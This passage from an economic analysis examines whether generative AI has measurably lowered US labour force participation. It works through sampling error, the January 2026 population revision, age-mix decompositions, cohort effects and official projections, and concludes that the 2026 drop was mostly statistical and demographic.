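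Local comparisons, however, would probably be less informative for AI. Car plants and furniture factories cluster in particular places, while almost every city has accountants, administrators and customer service staff. Exposure to AI therefore probably varies less between commuting zones than exposure to robots did, which would make estimates of its effect less precise. The robot estimate of 0.39 points is more than four times its standard error (its typical margin of chance error) of 0.09. If exposure had varied only a third as much, with everything else unchanged, the standard error would have been about 0.27, and economists could not have distinguished the same effect from zero.

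A good instrument would also be harder to find for AI than for robots. European factories adopted robots earlier than American ones, but generative AI reached offices in most rich countries at almost the same time. A comparison of commuting zones that found no effect of AI on participation would be weak evidence that there was none.

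## Checking whether a published fall is real

Robots and Chinese imports took many years to lower national participation by a few tenths of a percentage point. The published rate for Americans aged 16 and over fell by nine tenths of a point in six months, from 62.4% in December 2025 to 61.5% in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the lowest reading since 1976, excluding the pandemic. The prime-age rate also fell, from 84.0% in January to 83.3% in June.

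More than half of the overall fall involved no change in what anyone was doing, although commentators soon offered explanations ranging from discouraged jobseekers to a shortage of workers. Before asking whether AI caused a fall, an analyst needs to know how much of it could come from sampling error, the time of year, new population estimates or an ageing population.

### How far the rate moves by chance

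The participation rate comes from a sample of households, and a different sample would have given a slightly different rate. The BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives standard errors of 0.27 points for the participation rate of prime-age men and 0.34 points for that of prime-age women. Each sex makes up about half of the prime-age population, and the BLS treats the two errors as independent, so the standard error of the combined rate is about

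√[(0.5 × 0.27)² + (0.5 × 0.34)²] = 0.22 points

The BLS generally uses a 90% confidence level, which gives a margin of 1.645 standard errors on either side of an estimate. For the prime-age rate, that margin is 0.36 percentage points, or about 470,000 people. A published rate of 83.7% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 83.3% to 84.1%, and every monthly figure from January to October 2026 lies in that range.

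The chance error in a change between two months has to be calculated separately, because many of the same households answer both times. A household is surveyed for four months, left out for eight and surveyed again for four. Three-quarters of the households sampled in any month were therefore in the sample the month before, and half were in it a year before. Most people's answers don't change, so part of the chance error cancels out.

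The BLS's *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test* lists the smallest change that counts as statistically significant for people aged 16 and over. The table below uses its October 2026 figures, except for the 12-month threshold, which comes from the November 2025 edition. The prime-age column is a rough conversion that assumes the chance error in a rate p is proportional to √[p(100 − p) ÷ n], where n is the number of people sampled. This makes the prime-age thresholds about 1.1 times as large as those for people aged 16 and over.

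| Months between the two figures | Needed, ages 16 and over | Needed, prime age (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 points (673,000 people) | 0.27 points (350,000 people) |
| 3 | 0.32 points (878,000) | 0.35 points (460,000) |
| 9 | 0.37 points (1,010,000) | 0.41 points (530,000) |
| 12 | 0.40 points (1,083,000) | 0.44 points (580,000) |

Months at least 17 apart have no households in common, and the prime-age rate then has to change by about 0.5 points.

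The prime-age rate fell by 0.6 points between May and June 2026, more than twice the one-month threshold, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it. But between January and October, the prime-age rate fell by 0.3 points and the overall rate by 0.15 points, both within the margin of error. The overall rate's rise of 0.49 points between July and October was statistically significant, so by October the evidence for a recovery since July was stronger than the evidence for a fall since January.

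A 90% threshold also produces false alarms, since one comparison in ten will cross it when nothing has changed. The BLS's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* reports only two significant monthly changes in the unemployment rate between January 2024 and March 2026, and chance alone would produce about that many.

These margins are large compared with any effect AI is likely to have had so far. If employers had turned all the time that workers report saving with AI into job losses, the prime-age rate would have fallen by about a tenth of a point a year. At that pace, two single months would have to be about five years apart for a comparison between them to detect the fall. Averaging several months narrows the margins less than it would if each month's survey covered different households, because many households answer in more than one month. The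 BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives an example in which a three-month average has a standard error only 14% smaller than a single month's.

### Fewer households answer

The margins of error have widened because fewer households respond. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) shows the CPS response rate falling from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020 and below 70% in 2024. It reached 64% in November 2025, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. A federal government shutdown had just stopped the October survey, and the Census Bureau had not sent the letters that usually tell households to expect an interviewer's first visit.

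With 60,000 eligible households, a fall in the response rate from 90% to 64% cuts the number of interviews from 54,000 to 38,400. If nothing else changes, standard errors rise by about 19%. Miller and Pitts cite research suggesting that it now takes a two-month average of the unemployment rate to match the precision a single month's figure once had.

The problem may get worse in 2027. By February 2026 the response rate was back on its earlier downward trend, but only because households that had joined the sample before the shutdown were answering more often than expected, while those that joined afterwards were answering less often. The last of the households that joined before the shutdown will leave the sample by January 2027.

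Nonresponse can also bias the results. Research cited by Miller and Pitts found that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. If the survey's weights do not fully correct for this, the published participation rate may be too high. A change in the size of this bias could look like people entering or leaving the labour force, though a constant bias would not affect changes in the rate. The BLS's *CPS Response Rates* says that the estimates have remained reliable, but that a continued decline in response rates would gradually weaken the survey's ability to detect change.

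### The time of year

Participation varies with the time of year. Students look for summer jobs in June, and schools cut their payrolls by about 20% at the end of the spring term. The BLS uses data from past years to estimate these seasonal changes and remove them. This section uses the seasonally adjusted rates unless otherwise noted.

Seasonal adjustment can go wrong if the seasonal pattern changes, and it cannot remove one-off events. *USMNT team soars, job growth does not* (Gould, 2026) reports that analysts thought the football World Cup had added about 40,000 of the 57,000 jobs employers reported for June 2026. The BLS also re-estimates five years of seasonal factors once a year, so the June participation figure could still change.

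A simple test is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, which cancels any pattern that repeats every year. The table uses prime-age rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as published in November 2025 and October 2026.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 83.4% | 83.9% | +0.5 |
| June | 83.5% | 83.3% | −0.2 |
| July | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| August | 83.7% | 83.4% | −0.3 |
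| September | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.0 |

In both 2025 and 2026, the rate was low in July and 0.3 points higher by September. This could be a seasonal pattern that remains after seasonal adjustment, although two summers are too few to establish one. Such a pattern could explain part of the 2026 recovery, but not the drop in June 2026, because the rate rose slightly between May and June 2025.

The fall also looks much smaller in a yearly comparison. The prime-age rate in June 2026 was 0.7 percentage points lower than in January, but only 0.2 points lower than in June 2025. From July to September, it averaged 83.5%, compared with 83.6% a year earlier.

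### New population estimates

The CPS measures what people in the sampled households are doing, but it does not count the population. The Census Bureau separately estimates the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, and the survey's weights make the sample match those estimates, called population controls. A new set replaces the old one each January.

Suppose a town has 80 adults under 65 and 20 older adults, and 75% of the younger group and 20% of the older group are in the labour force. Its participation rate is 64%. If a new population estimate changes the counts to 78 and 22, the rate drops to 62.9%, even though nobody's survey answers changed.

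Something similar happened to the US figures in January 2026. To measure the effect, the BLS recalculated its December 2025 figures, before seasonal adjustment, with the new population controls and published the results in *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

| December 2025 | As published | With new controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 274.8 million | 274.6 million | −0.2 million |
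| Labour force | 170.7 million | 169.3 million | −1.4 million |
| Outside the labour force | 104.1 million | 105.3 million | +1.2 million |
| Participation rate | 62.1% | 61.7% | −0.4 points |
| Employment–population ratio | 59.6% | 59.1% | −0.5 points |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.0 points |

The total population barely changed, but its make-up shifted. The Census Bureau had been combining totals from the 2020 census with age and sex details from other sources, but now took those details from the census too. The new estimates contained fewer men aged 25 to 54, who mostly work, and more women aged 65 and over, who mostly don't. They also reflected lower net immigration.

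The BLS did not revise its figures for December 2025 and earlier when it introduced new population controls, so their whole effect appears as a sudden drop in January 2026. Its significance tables do not account for this effect either. In March 2026 the participation rate was 0.62 percentage points lower than a year earlier, more than the 0.36 needed for statistical significance. Subtracting the 0.4 points due to the new controls leaves a fall of 0.22 points, which is not significant. The unrounded effect of the controls is nearer 0.46 points, which would reduce the fall to 0.16.

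### Did the labour force shrink?

The same break distorts the number of people in the labour force. In December 2026 Rainey reported that the US labour force had shrunk by a million over the past year. But the official figures for November 2025 and November 2026 use different population controls, so subtracting one from the other does not give the true change. Some readers took the reported fall to mean that workers were giving up, while Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, saw a strong economy running out of people to hire.

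The BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* offers a more consistent history back to April 2020. For each month and each measure, such as the labour force or employment, the BLS calculates

experimental estimate = official estimate × population factor × composition factor

The population factor is the new estimate of the total population for that month divided by the old one. The composition factor captures the effect of the changed mix of people. The BLS calculates it once for each measure, from the December 2025 data, and applies it to every month. For the labour force it is

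169.306 ÷ (170.723 × 274.585 ÷ 274.816) = 0.9925

The official labour force in November 2025 was 171.57 million. Multiplying that by 0.9925, and by December's population factor of 0.9992, gives about 170.15 million. The November 2026 figure was about 170.5 million, so the published figures show a loss of just over a million, but the corrected ones show a gain of about 360,000. Berger, using the BLS's own series, puts the gain at 337,000. Either gain is well below the previous year's, which was more than a million. The same correction shrinks the fall in the participation rate over the year from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.2.

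The series relies on the strong assumption that the old estimates got the mix of people wrong by the same proportion in every month since April 2020. If the error built up gradually, the series understates how far participation fell between 2020 and 2025. But the assumption matters little for the year to November 2026, because the BLS measured the composition factor only a month after that year began.

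The BLS warns against joining the series to official figures from before April 2020. It has not produced versions for age groups because it lacks the detailed monthly population estimates needed. The correction may not be final. Berger notes that the Census Bureau was due to publish new population estimates within weeks, which could still show a shrinking labour force.

### Separating age mix from behaviour

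Even with perfect population estimates, the overall rate falls as more people reach retirement age. A shift-share decomposition separates that effect from changes in participation within each age group. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used one to analyse the fall between December 2025 and June 2026 in *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026).

Write P for the overall rate, p for an age group's participation rate and s for its share of the population. Δ means the change over the period, a bar means the average of the first and last values, and Σ means adding up across age groups. The decomposition is

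ΔP = Σ s̄ × Δp + Σ (p̄ − P̄) × Δs(revision) + Σ (p̄ − P̄) × Δs(ageing)

The first term measures the effect of changes in participation within age groups, which Bick calls behaviour. The other two measure the effect of groups growing or shrinking. If a group participates less than average, p̄ − P̄ is negative and growth in that group pulls the overall rate down. To separate the January revision from ordinary ageing, Bick extended each group's 2025 trend in population share and treated the January jump away from that trend as the revision.

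The first four columns of figures below are Bick's. The last two come from putting his figures into the formula, with the revision and ageing combined.

| Age | Rate, June 2026 | Change in rate | Share of population | Change in share | Effect of behaviour | Effect of age mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 55.2% | −0.27 | 14.4% | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 25–54 | 83.3% | −0.47 | 47.3% | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
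| 55–64 | 66.2% | −0.68 | 14.7% | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 65 and over | 19.0% | +0.13 | 23.6% | +0.84 | +0.03 | −0.36 |
| Total | 61.6% | −0.82 | 100% | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.49 |

People aged 65 and over were slightly more likely to be in the labour force in June than in December, but they account for about 0.33 percentage points of the fall, or 40%, because the survey now counts more of them. Bick's own split of the total follows.

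| Cause | Contribution | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 population revision | −0.35 points | 43% |
| Ongoing ageing | −0.14 points | 16% |
| Behaviour within age groups | −0.33 points | 41% |

The total is 0.82 points instead of the published 0.90 because seasonally adjusted rates for separate groups do not add up exactly to the adjusted overall rate.

Behaviour therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the fall, and behaviour among people of prime age for about a quarter. Nearly all of the behaviour effect came in June. Up to May, behaviour had contributed only 0.09 points of a 0.56-point fall. By October the prime-age rate was within about a tenth of a point of its December level. Ending the calculation in October would therefore shrink the prime-age behaviour effect from 0.22 points to about 0.05.

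Employ America, a US policy research group, made a similar calculation for July 2025 to July 2026 and concluded that the fall in participation mostly reflected the ageing of the population. It attributed 0.55 points (69%) of the 0.80-point fall to changes in the age mix and another 0.11 points to lower participation among people aged 65 and over. That leaves about 0.14 points for everyone younger.

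The two results are closer than they look. Employ America did not separate the January revision from ordinary ageing, and Bick's figures for the two add up to 60% of the fall. The remaining gap probably has two main causes. Employ America covered a full year, which includes twice as much ordinary ageing, and it used narrower age groups, which are available only without seasonal adjustment. In a wide age group, the effect of ageing can look like a change in behaviour. If the average age within the 55-to-64 group rises, the group's participation falls even if people of each exact age behave as before. Employ America acknowledges that using the broader, seasonally adjusted groups would have given age mix a smaller role.

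Bick's split is more useful for judging the events of 2026, because the January revision mostly corrected for earlier ageing, which implies that participation in 2025 was already lower than the published figures showed. Over longer periods, ageing has the largest effect. Between June 2019 and June 2026 the overall rate fell by 1.5 points, while changes in the make-up of the population alone would have lowered it by 1.7, so participation within age groups rose slightly on balance.

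### The June drop and the recovery

The checks so far do not explain one large movement, the fall in the prime-age rate between May and June. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 84.0% from December 2025 to May 2026. It then fell from 83.9% in May to 83.3% in June, equivalent to roughly three-quarters of a million people. Bick found no other one-month move of that size since January 1968, outside the early months of the pandemic.

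The fall was uneven across groups. The employment–population ratio fell by 0.9 points for prime-age men and 0.3 points for prime-age women, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington. Participation fell most among people aged 25 to 29, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. MacroMicro, an investment research service, found that the labour force aged 25 to 34 had shrunk by 765,000, which would account for nearly all of the prime-age fall. It also reported that the foreign-born labour force had shrunk by 740,000.

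CEPR acknowledged that monthly data are erratic but argued that a fall this large "almost certainly reflects something real". Bick was more cautious, pointing out that June's fall had largely reversed a rise that began in late summer 2025. He said June was probably a correction if the rate settled at its familiar level over the next few months, but that people's behaviour was probably changing if the rate kept falling.

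The prime-age participation rate stopped falling. It was 83.4% in July and August and 83.7% in September, and October's employment figures imply 83.7% again. The prime-age employment–population ratio did not change in November, so participation could have changed only as much as prime-age unemployment did. If prime-age unemployment fell by a tenth of a point, as the overall unemployment rate did, participation was about 83.6%.

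The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its description accordingly. In early September, *The Employment Situation — August 2026* (2026) reported that overall participation had fallen by half a percentage point since January. Two months later, the bureau reported "little net change" between January and October.

The recovery, and other figures from the same survey, weaken most of the explanations that people offered in the summer.

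The number of discouraged workers barely changed, though it should have jumped if jobseekers had given up, which was the most common reading of the fall. It was about 475,000 in both January and April and 476,000 in July, after the fall, according to the BLS. The wider group of marginally attached workers grew by only 14,000 between April and July.

Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, told Fortune that employers were running out of people to hire. Ageing and lower immigration do limit the number of workers, but they act slowly, so they cannot easily explain why the labour force shrank by 720,000 in June (Gould's figure) and then grew by 1.3 million between June and October.

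KPMG also pointed to a surge in retirements, which may have contributed to the fall among people aged 55 to 64. Retirements cannot explain a fall concentrated among people in their twenties and early thirties.

**Immigration.** The reported drop in the foreign-born labour force suggests that stricter immigration enforcement may have played a part, but that count is less reliable than most because the population controls do not cover whether people were born abroad. The controls do cover Hispanic people, whose participation rate rose from 66.0% in June to 68.0% in October. They account for about 1.2 million of the 1.3 million people added to the labour force over those months. Some may have stayed away from work in June and then returned, or the households that answered in June may have been unusual.

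The timing of the June fall does not fit AI layoffs, although the ages involved might seem to, since the evidence for AI's effect on employment is strongest among young workers. AI layoffs should raise unemployment months before they lower participation, but in June people left the labour force while the unemployment rate edged down. The prime-age participation rate then regained about two-thirds of the loss within three months. AI also does not obviously explain why the recovery was concentrated among Hispanic workers.

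Most likely, an unusual sample exaggerated a smaller, temporary fall. The survey cannot show how much of the published fall was chance and how much was real, and AI could still have had a small effect either way. But by the autumn it was no longer reasonable to read the June figure as a sign of mass displacement.

### What the prime-age rate still leaves in

Restricting the figures to ages 25 to 54 removes the largest distortion, the growing number of people over 65, but it slightly increases sampling error because the rate is based on fewer people.

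Using the prime-age rate removes only part of the effect of new population controls. The January 2026 revision cut the prime-age share of the adult population by 0.51 points, or about 1.4 million people, most of them men. About 89% of prime-age men are in the labour force, compared with 78% of prime-age women. If all 1.4 million were men, men's share of the prime-age population fell by about half a point, which would lower the prime-age rate by about 0.06 points even if nobody's behaviour changed. That is small compared with the June drop, but it is more than half of the 0.1 points a year that AI might have caused in the extreme case. The published rate rose by 0.2 points that January, so readers could not have detected the effect from the rate alone.

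The age mix can also shift within the prime-age range. A large generation entering its late twenties, when some people are still studying, affects the average differently from one entering its early fifties, when poor health is more common. Using narrower age groups corrects for this but increases sampling error. It does not correct for differences between generations. Each year the oldest prime-age people turn 55 and a new group turns 25, so over a decade about a third of the prime-age population is replaced by people who may participate more or less than their predecessors did at the same age.

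## Allowing for differences between generations

If the people who turn 25 each year participate less than those who turn 55, the prime-age rate falls even if nobody changes their behaviour. Economists call people born in the same year or few years a cohort, and a lasting difference between cohorts a cohort effect.

Suppose there are equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 54. Of those born before 2000, 84% participate in every year of their prime age, and of those born later, 81% do. The prime-age rate is 84% until 2024. In 2025 the first of the younger generation turn 25, and the rate slips to 83.9%. It reaches 83.0% in 2034 and 81.0% in 2054, when the last of the older generation have left. In general, when cohorts are the same size,

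yearly change in the rate = (entering cohort's effect − leaving cohort's effect) ÷ 30

A difference of three percentage points between generations therefore lowers the participation rate by a tenth of a point a year for 30 years. That is about as fast as AI could have lowered it if employers had cut jobs to match all the time AI saved.

### Women's rise and men's decline

Differences between generations in the United States have been much larger than three points, and they have gone in opposite directions for women and men. The table, based on Economic Policy Institute figures, shows the total percentage-point change in prime-age participation and the average unemployment for each period.

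| Period | Women | Men | Average unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1995 | +13.2 | −2.8 | 6.9% |
| 1995–2000 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 4.6% |
| 2000–2014 | −2.8 | −3.4 | 6.5% |
| 2014–2024 | +4.0 | +1.1 | 4.7% |

Women's participation began rising well before 1979. *Labor Force Participation* (1999), an article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, found that women born between 1926 and 1945 dominated the changes in participation from 1950 to 1998. Later generations went to college in greater numbers, married and had children later, and entered well-paid occupations that had been almost closed to their mothers. Women's participation rose quickly through the 1980s despite high unemployment, which suggests that the job market was not the main cause. The rise stalled in the United States around 2000 but continued in other rich countries, so the Economic Policy Institute partly blames a lack of support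 for parents and carers. US women's participation reached a record 77.9% in 2024, and the spread of remote work may have helped.

Participation among prime-age men fell from 94.4% in 1979 to 88.2% in 2014, most steeply among those without a college degree. The institute mainly blames weak demand for their work. Factories and the armed forces, which had employed many of these men, cut jobs, and unemployment was high for long periods. Incarceration rates quadrupled in the 1980s and 1990s, leaving many men, especially Black men, with criminal records that put employers off. The institute also lists opioid use as a cause, though Abraham and Kearney found too little evidence to measure its effect.

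Remy Levin, a behavioural economist at the University of Connecticut, puts more weight on how men see their choices. In Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026), Levin said that disability payments had made it easier to live without a job, and that it may have become more acceptable not to work or to stay with one's parents. Men's beliefs about what they will get from working also matter, and Levin's own research connects the decline to their experience of the job market over their lives. Levin describes a decline that continued through good and bad economic times until 2015. But after that it reversed more easily than a permanent change in attitudes would have. Men's participation rose with the strong job market, to 89.3% in 2024, and Black men's returned to its level in 2000.

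Education complicates these comparisons. Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026) report in *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976–2024* that participation among prime-age people with at most a high school education fell from 78.6% in 1996–2004 to 74.6% in 2016–24, while among those with more education it fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. The better-educated group also grew from 56% to 66% of the prime-age population. When the shift-share method is applied to these figures, the falls within the two groups would have lowered the prime-age rate by 2.4 points, but rising education added back 0.9. Some of the fall among the less educated may also reflect a change in who belongs to that group, since many people who would once have stopped at high school now go further.

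### Age, year and year of birth

To measure cohort effects, economists often start from the age–period–cohort model:

participation = age effect + year effect + cohort effect

The age effect covers whatever is typical of a stage of life, such as poor health in the early fifties. The year effect covers whatever affects everyone at once, such as a recession. The cohort effect covers lifelong differences between people born in different years. The data cannot separate steady trends in the three effects. Suppose participation looked like this.

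| Age | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| 40 | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| 50 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

One explanation is that conditions worsened over time, lowering everyone's participation by one point per decade, whatever their age or generation. Another is that each generation's participation is one point lower than that of the generation born ten years earlier, and people also lose one point for every ten years they age, while the year itself has no effect. Under this second explanation, if 30-year-olds in 2000, born in 1970, have a rate of 90%, then 50-year-olds in 2000 also have a rate of 90%, because being born 20 years earlier adds two points and being 20 years older removes two. People who are 30 in 2020 were born 20 years after the first group, so their rate is 88%. Both explanations fit all nine figures exactly.

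The trouble is that year of birth equals year minus age. If participation changes by a for each year of age, by p for each calendar year and by c for each later year of birth, then

a × age + p × year + c × (year − age) = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year

The data determine only two combinations of the linear effects of age (a), calendar year (p) and birth year (c): a − c and p + c. Adding the same amount to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every participation rate unchanged, so a larger survey would not separate the three effects.

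Whether the decline is a year effect or a cohort effect changes the forecast. Suppose its cause disappears in 2020. If it was a year effect, the prime-age rate stays at 88%. If it was a cohort effect, people born after 1995 participate no less than those born in 1995, but the rate keeps falling until about 2050, by another 1.5 percentage points, as older generations with higher participation leave the prime-age group.

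Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. Age and cohort effects could not together produce a fall in participation at every age in one year and a recovery in the next. A generation's participation later in life can also show whether an apparent cohort effect lasts. The next table follows three generations using BLS figures.

| Born about | At 25–34 | At 35–44 | At 45–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | 82.8% (2005) | 82.1% (2015) | 82.5% (2025) |
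| 1981–90 | 81.0% (2015) | 84.4% (2025) | |
| 1991–2000 | 83.6% (2025) | | |

A weak job market explains much of the apparent difference between generations in 2015. People aged 25 to 34 then had a participation rate 1.8 percentage points lower than people of that age had ten years earlier, which could reasonably have suggested that their generation was less attached to work. By 2025, when they were 35 to 44, their rate was 2.3 points higher than their predecessors' had been at that age.

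A cohort's membership also changes somewhat as immigrants join it and some people leave the country. Hotchkiss found in *Digging Deeper Into Declining Labor Force Participation* that a smaller foreign-born share of the population and lower participation among the foreign-born both helped lower the overall rate in the year to August 2025.

### Hornstein and Kudlyak's model

Andreas Hornstein and Marianna Kudlyak, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and San Francisco, published the most detailed recent attempt to separate these effects in May 2026. They divided the CPS sample for 1976 to 2024 into 44 groups. Four of them cover men and women aged 16–19 and 20–24. The other 40 combine five older age groups (25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64 and 65 and over) with sex and four levels of education. For each group in each year,

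participation = average cohort effect of its members + age effect + cyclical effect + random error

Hornstein and Kudlyak assume that a cohort's effect stays the same for life, and that each new cohort's effect equals the previous one's plus a random step up or down. Age effects can also change by random steps, so people in their sixties can start retiring later whatever year they were born. The age effect is fixed only for the youngest group in each part of the model, which among adults is ages 25 to 34. The cyclical effect responds to movements in unemployment with a delay of up to three years, and always fades.

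These assumptions let the model separate the effects. The business cycle is the only year effect in the model, and because it fades it cannot produce a lasting trend, so the model attributes a lasting fall among people aged 25 to 34 to a cohort effect. Ten years later the same people are 35 to 44, and if participation in that group has fallen by a different amount, the model treats the difference as a change in the age effect. Among men who did not finish high school, for example, a gap opened at ages 25 to 34 from about 1980 and reached the older groups one after another. Hornstein and Kudlyak prove that a simplified version of the model has only one solution, but that does not show that the assumptions are true.

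The San Francisco Fed's *How Labor Force Participation Has Diverged Across Genders* (2026) summarises the results by sex. The figures are in percentage points, cover everyone aged 16 and over, and exclude the effects of the business cycle.

| Source of change, 1976–2024 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | −4 | −4 |
| Rising education | +3 | +6 |
| Participation within groups | −9 | +6 |
| Total | −10.1 | +8.2 |

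Differences between generations account for almost all of the changes within groups. Successive generations of men participated less, while participation rose with each generation of women until those who started work around 2000. About a third of the decline within groups of men came from those under 25, whom the prime-age rate excludes.

Hornstein and Kudlyak use the results to question whether robots and Chinese imports explain the fall in participation. Men's participation had been falling since the late 1970s, before either shock was large. They also argue that displacement should have raised unemployment, but the underlying unemployment rate fell from about 8% in 1976 to 5% in 2024. The timing is persuasive for the early decades, but the unemployment argument is weaker because, in the places hit hardest, about three-quarters of the additional people without work were not looking for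 it.

The model's estimate of the trend has also changed. *Aggregate Labor Force Participation and Unemployment and Demographic Trends* (Hornstein and Kudlyak, 2019) projected that trend participation would fall from 62.7% in 2018 to 61.1% in 2028. A steady fall would have brought it to about 61.7% in 2024, but the 2026 version's estimate for that year is 62.3%. The difference of 0.6 points is about six times the largest effect that AI is likely to have had in a year.

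### The official projections

An analyst could use the BLS's ten-year projections of participation as a baseline. The latest set, from August 2026, runs to 2035.

| Group | 2025 | 2035 (projected) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 62.4% | 61.1% | −1.3 |
| Prime age | 83.6% | 82.9% | −0.7 |
| Prime-age men | 89.4% | 88.0% | −1.4 |
| Prime-age women | 77.8% | 77.9% | +0.1 |
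| Men aged 25–34 | 89.4% | 87.1% | −2.3 |
| Women aged 25–34 | 77.9% | 78.8% | +1.0 |

The previous set of projections was similar. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, it showed prime-age participation falling from 83.6% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2034, with the largest declines among Hispanic and white men aged 25 to 29. In both sets, the prime-age rate falls by 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points a year. An analyst who expected the rate to stay level would mistake this decline for an effect of something new.

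Hornstein and Kudlyak expect a slower decline than the BLS. Their trend for everyone aged 16 and over falls by about 1.5 points in 20 years, while the BLS expects almost as large a fall in ten. Both attribute the decline mainly to ageing. Hornstein and Kudlyak keep the latest age and cohort effects constant and allow for rising education, whereas the BLS projects each group's rate from that group's long-term history. *Labor force projections to 2024* (Toossi, 2015) describes the BLS groups as based on age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not education.

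Past projections have missed by far more than the drift they were meant to capture. A BLS table, *Civilian labor force participation rates by sex, age, race, and Hispanic origin*, projected in the early 2000s that 85.1% of prime-age people and 79.3% of prime-age women would participate in 2012. The actual figures were 81.4% and 74.5%. The long rise in women's participation had already stopped, and a deep recession followed. The next large error was in the opposite direction. Toossi's figures, which started from the weak job market of 2014, imply a prime-age rate of 81.2% in 2024, but the actual rate was 83.6%.

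Other forecasts have done little better. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics checked its projections for 2004 to 2014, a naive model beat them in most cases. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, also kept predicting declines that had not happened by late 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *The U.S. labor market keeps beating projections*. The Economic Policy Institute concludes that nobody can reliably identify long-term trends while the job market is weak.

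BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress at its historical pace. It warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster. The projection is therefore closer to a baseline without an AI shock than to a forecast of AI's effects, although it starts from 2025 data, which may already include some of those effects.

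### When a trend hides the effect of AI

A cohort model works worst if AI mainly stops people from starting careers, and the employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations suggests that it might. As an invented example, suppose the participation rate of each cohort turning 25 from 2023 onwards is three points lower than it would have been without AI, and the effect lasts. The prime-age rate would fall by 0.1 points a year, leaving it 0.4 points lower by 2026, when four cohorts are affected, and a full point lower by 2032.

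If Hornstein and Kudlyak re-estimated their model in 2032, they would have to count this fall as a cohort effect, because it would be a lasting change among people aged 25 to 34. The model would correctly show that newer generations participate less, but an analyst who subtracted the trend would find almost no sign of AI in the remainder, and the cohort effect would look like a continuation of the old decline among young men. Hornstein and Kudlyak caution that their cohort and age effects summarise changes without attributing them to causes such as automation, health or policy.

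Young people might also stop looking for work because they expect AI to eliminate jobs. Levin told Marketplace that young men who read online that there will be no jobs may see no point in looking for one. Participation would then fall in the youngest cohorts even if AI had not yet put anyone out of work.

One way to keep AI from influencing the estimated trend is to use only data from before 2022, since generative AI was not in wide use until after ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. The analyst then holds the trend fixed and gives later cohorts the last cohort effect estimated before the cutoff. Combining the group trends with the actual population in each later year gives an expected participation rate to compare with the actual one.

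The drawback is that this requires forecasting several years ahead, which introduces errors. Data ending in 2021 would include the pandemic, when participation was unusually low, so the examples below use data only up to 2019. They extend straight lines through the prime-age rate and compare each with the actual rate of 83.7% in October 2026.

| Trend fixed in 2019 | Implied rate in 2026 | Actual rate minus implied rate |
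|---|---|---|
| Continue the rise of 2015–19 | 85.5% | −1.8 points |
| No change after 2019 | 82.5% | +1.2 points |
| Continue the decline of 1997–2019 | 82.0% | +1.7 points |

An analyst could conclude that something had lowered participation by almost two points since 2019, or raised it by nearly as much. A cohort model would probably narrow this range, but the errors in past projections suggest that the range would still be much wider than any likely effect of AI. The gap between actual and projected participation would also include the effects of everything else that changed after the cutoff, such as remote work and immigration.

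A fixed trend can also miss an effect of AI that works through education. If young people who cannot find a first job stay at university and earn higher degrees, they move into groups with higher participation rates. If a model uses the actual education levels of each later year, its estimate of normal participation will rise because of AI. Projecting education levels from pre-2022 trends as well avoids this but requires another forecast.

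Looking separately at the youngest prime-age people can reveal a fall in participation sooner. In the invented example, participation at ages 25 to 29 would fall by 0.6 points a year for five years, six times as fast as the prime-age rate. This group is about a sixth of the prime-age population, so its margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide. Two monthly figures at least 17 months apart would therefore have to differ by about 1.2 points to show a change, compared with 0.5 for the whole prime-age rate. The fall would be that large after about two years for the younger group and five years for the whole prime-age population.

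A fall in participation among young adults could have causes other than AI. According to BLS's *Labor force participation projections among age groups from 2014 to 2024* (2015), participation at ages 25 to 29 fell from 84.6% in 1999 to 80.5% in 2014, long before generative AI. A sudden break between people who turned 25 just before 2022 and those who turned 25 just after would be better evidence than a gradual decline, because age, year and cohort effects can all produce steady trends. The BLS already expects participation to fall among men aged 25 to 34 and rise among women of the same age, so a lasting fall among young women would be much harder to explain as the continuation of an old trend.

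## Allowing for the business cycle

Ageing and differences between generations change the participation rate slowly. Recessions also lower it, with a long delay. Participation can keep falling for years after unemployment has peaked, so a low rate today may result from a downturn that ended some time ago.

### Why recessions lower participation

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2015) found that during recessions unemployed people are less likely to leave the labour force, and people outside it are more likely to start looking for work. So when participation falls in a recession, the cause is not unemployed people giving up more often. Their paper, *On the importance of the participation margin for labor market fluctuations*, linked the CPS answers of the same people from one month to the next.

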